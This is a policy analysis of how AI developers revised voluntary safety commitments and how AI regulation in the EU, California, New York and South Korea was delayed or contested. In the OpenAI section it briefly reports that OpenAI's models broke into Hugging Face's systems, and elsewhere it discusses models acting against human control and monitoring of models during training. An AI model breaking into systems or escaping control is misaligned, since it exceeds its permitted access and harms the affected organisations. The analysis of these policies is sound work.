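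In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) described more practical problems. It had expected its thresholds to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, but its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, and passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies end. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", and said that some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible without government help. The research organisation RAND had concluded in a report that the highest level of security was not currently possible.

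According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators were involved.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". That slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic still promises to publish risk reports every three to six months and to have outsiders review some of them. But Mowshowitz also thought it was better to admit the experiment was over than to pretend it was working. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though they too prefer honesty to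 a promise the company would not keep.

Anthropic dropped the pause from its voluntary policy less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. It kept its legal commitments in a separate document, so it could rewrite the voluntary policy without changing what California could enforce. Nothing in Anthropic's explanation suggests that it dropped the pause to avoid a penalty, but a company that expects a court to read its promises has good reason to keep the most demanding ones out of its legal document. OpenAI similarly describes its compliance document as focused on "specific regulatory obligations".

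### Four more revisions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also said the company "would strongly consider pausing" in situations that its two promises did not cover. Anthropic first made this addition in April and described it as mostly a clarification, but outsiders can't check whether the company has strongly considered pausing.

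Anthropic also reduced scrutiny inside the company. It had promised to share its complete risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July, it changed this to at least 200 employees, with a lightly edited version for the rest, because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive.

Anthropic also redefined when AI has sped up AI research enough to count as a severe risk. In February, the test was whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. By July, a model also met the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, the rate of progress had to be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and the trend had to point to further acceleration. AI tools that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not meet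 the threshold.

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November that it had met the redefined threshold, based mainly on what it expected from future models. A company that keeps redefining a threshold as it gets closer invites suspicion, but the new definition did not stop Anthropic from admitting that it had reached this one. Its two promises to delay are now much less hypothetical, although probably neither applies while its main competitors are so close behind.

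### What Google removed and what it added

In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025), Google removed a statement that its adoption of safeguards might depend on other companies. It also removed a sentence saying that it might put "deployment or further development on hold" if safeguards were insufficient. That sentence had never been a firm promise, and Google still required internal approval before releasing a model that had reached a dangerous capability. But it said that the safeguards governing a model's release were not a condition for developing the model further.

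Google later brought back the comparison with rivals in another form. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it can now consider other public models. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google wrote, the extra risk from its own release is "likely low". Google can also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models. It therefore no longer needs to suspend its framework to respond to a careless rival, because it can consider the rival's conduct within the framework.

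Google DeepMind (2025) said the new version focused the strictest measures on the most critical threats. This doesn't obviously explain why Google removed the sentence about a hold. Google also added criteria for accepting risk and began to use the AI Act's term "systemic risk", so it may also have been preparing for EU enforcement.

Some later changes were stricter. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added a lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. It raised the recommended security for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also closed a small loophole by deleting the words "for example" from the conditions for accepting a risk, which version 3.0 had listed only as examples. It did not restore the sentence about a hold.

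### When a rival's carelessness is a good excuse

The argument that a careless rival makes a developer's own safeguards less useful is partly right. Suppose a public model with few safeguards creates a 10 percent chance that someone uses it in a serious attack. A second such model might add very little to that risk, because the attacker could already use the first.

The argument doesn't work for accidents, because a rival's carelessness doesn't excuse a company for adding to the risk. If each of two companies has an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its own model, the chance that at least one of them does is 19 percent, nearly double the risk from one company alone.

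Google seems to recognise this difference. It considers the safeguards on other public models when it judges the risk that people will misuse its own, but not when it judges the risk that a model will act against human control. Neither Google's security rule nor Anthropic's 2025 footnote makes this distinction.

Clauses like these could also spread carelessness. If a developer with no framework releases a dangerous model, its competitors can all relax their safeguards at once, even if they had intended to be careful. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective limits the damage, but a company can keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than the least careful developer. AI developers also don't face the certain penalty that keeps a core of firms cooperating in Dawson and Segerson's model.

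### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI showed that a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly. On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. The company also expanded its monitoring of models during training, and estimated that this would add about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

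OpenAI did not make the pause depend on what its rivals did, and said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". This is evidence against the claim that no company can slow down by itself, but it is weak evidence about longer pauses. OpenAI's training-data summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September, 15 days after the announcement, so the delay to that model may have been short. Anthropic's old policy would have required it to wait for as long as its security was inadequate.

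OpenAI's reason for pausing is also uncertain. The company had just had an embarrassing public failure, and on 2 August the EU's AI Office had gained the power to fine it. Either could have led it to pause even without a voluntary framework. OpenAI said it would revise its framework to cover these new safeguards, so its conduct changed before its written promise did.

### Postponing a law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI built into products such as machinery. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause. Mistral also signed the code of practice for general-purpose models that summer, so a company can volunteer to follow one set of rules while lobbying to delay another.

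The European Commission proposed a delay that November, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. This was a reasonable concern, since a company that guessed the requirements might have had to redo the work. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. A company that had prepared on time had spent its money 16 months early. In the earlier example, where a firm saves 3 million for each year it waits, a firm that did nothing would save 4 million over those 16 months. Once the Commission proposed the delay, firms had a strong reason to stop preparing and wait for the vote.

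It is hard to tell how many of them did, because most of the preparation is internal work, such as assessing risks and keeping records, which outsiders can't count the way they counted training-data summaries. The larger effect may come later, since a firm that has seen the EU move a deadline at the last minute could reasonably expect another delay and wait longer next time.

The delay did not apply to providers of general-purpose models. Their unchanged enforcement date probably helped prompt several large developers to publish training-data summaries shortly before it.

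### Suing to block a law

California passed a law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data from 1 January 2026. On 29 December 2025, xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets and would violate its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

xAI's conduct in Europe weakens its argument about trade secrets. By August 2026, it had published a training-data summary under the AI Act, so some disclosure was evidently tolerable. However, the EU's template makes some allowance for trade secrets, and xAI could argue that California's law offers less protection.

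A lawsuit can be worth filing even if the company expects to lose, because it may delay enforcement or make a regulator more cautious about how it reads the law. This option is mainly open to companies that can afford the lawyers. But unlike private lobbying, a lawsuit forces a company to state its objections in public, where a judge and its critics can test them.

### Drafting the rules

Anthropic drafted its own AI bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill under discussion. Under Anthropic's draft, the people who evaluate AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this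 wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. The rules would let the government block risky training, and might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

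David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He meant that a company was shaping regulation to serve itself. Large developers can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than new competitors can. The leading companies also already do some of this work, so a law requiring it would cost them less than a smaller company trying to catch up.

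Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on the grounds that restraint by one company could let careless competitors take the lead, and it uses the same argument to call for a rule that binds all of them. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic said its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers had to prove that their systems were safe, and whether their arguments were good enough. A company might weaken its unilateral promises and lobby for a law because it sincerely held this view, or because it wanted to look responsible while Congress did nothing.

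A proposal's details are better evidence than the motive behind it. A mandatory wait would restrict Anthropic itself, and the power to block training would go further than anything the company now promises to do alone. A federal law that overrode California's, however, could remove duties Anthropic already has. The leaked draft therefore gave critics more reason for suspicion than Amodei's later plan did.

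### Windows still open

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. Companies there are in the same position as AI developers in the EU were until August. But the end of the grace period may make less difference than in the EU, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A large developer has more to fear from bad publicity or an order to change its product.

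New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days. By February 2026, Anthropic was already listing the act among the laws whose requirements it addressed through public documents such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it had written for California, so this early compliance probably took little extra work. The 72-hour deadline requires more preparation, because a company must be able to detect an incident, investigate it and decide whether to report it within three days. Developers do that work internally, so outsiders may not see who has done it until the first serious incident of 2027.
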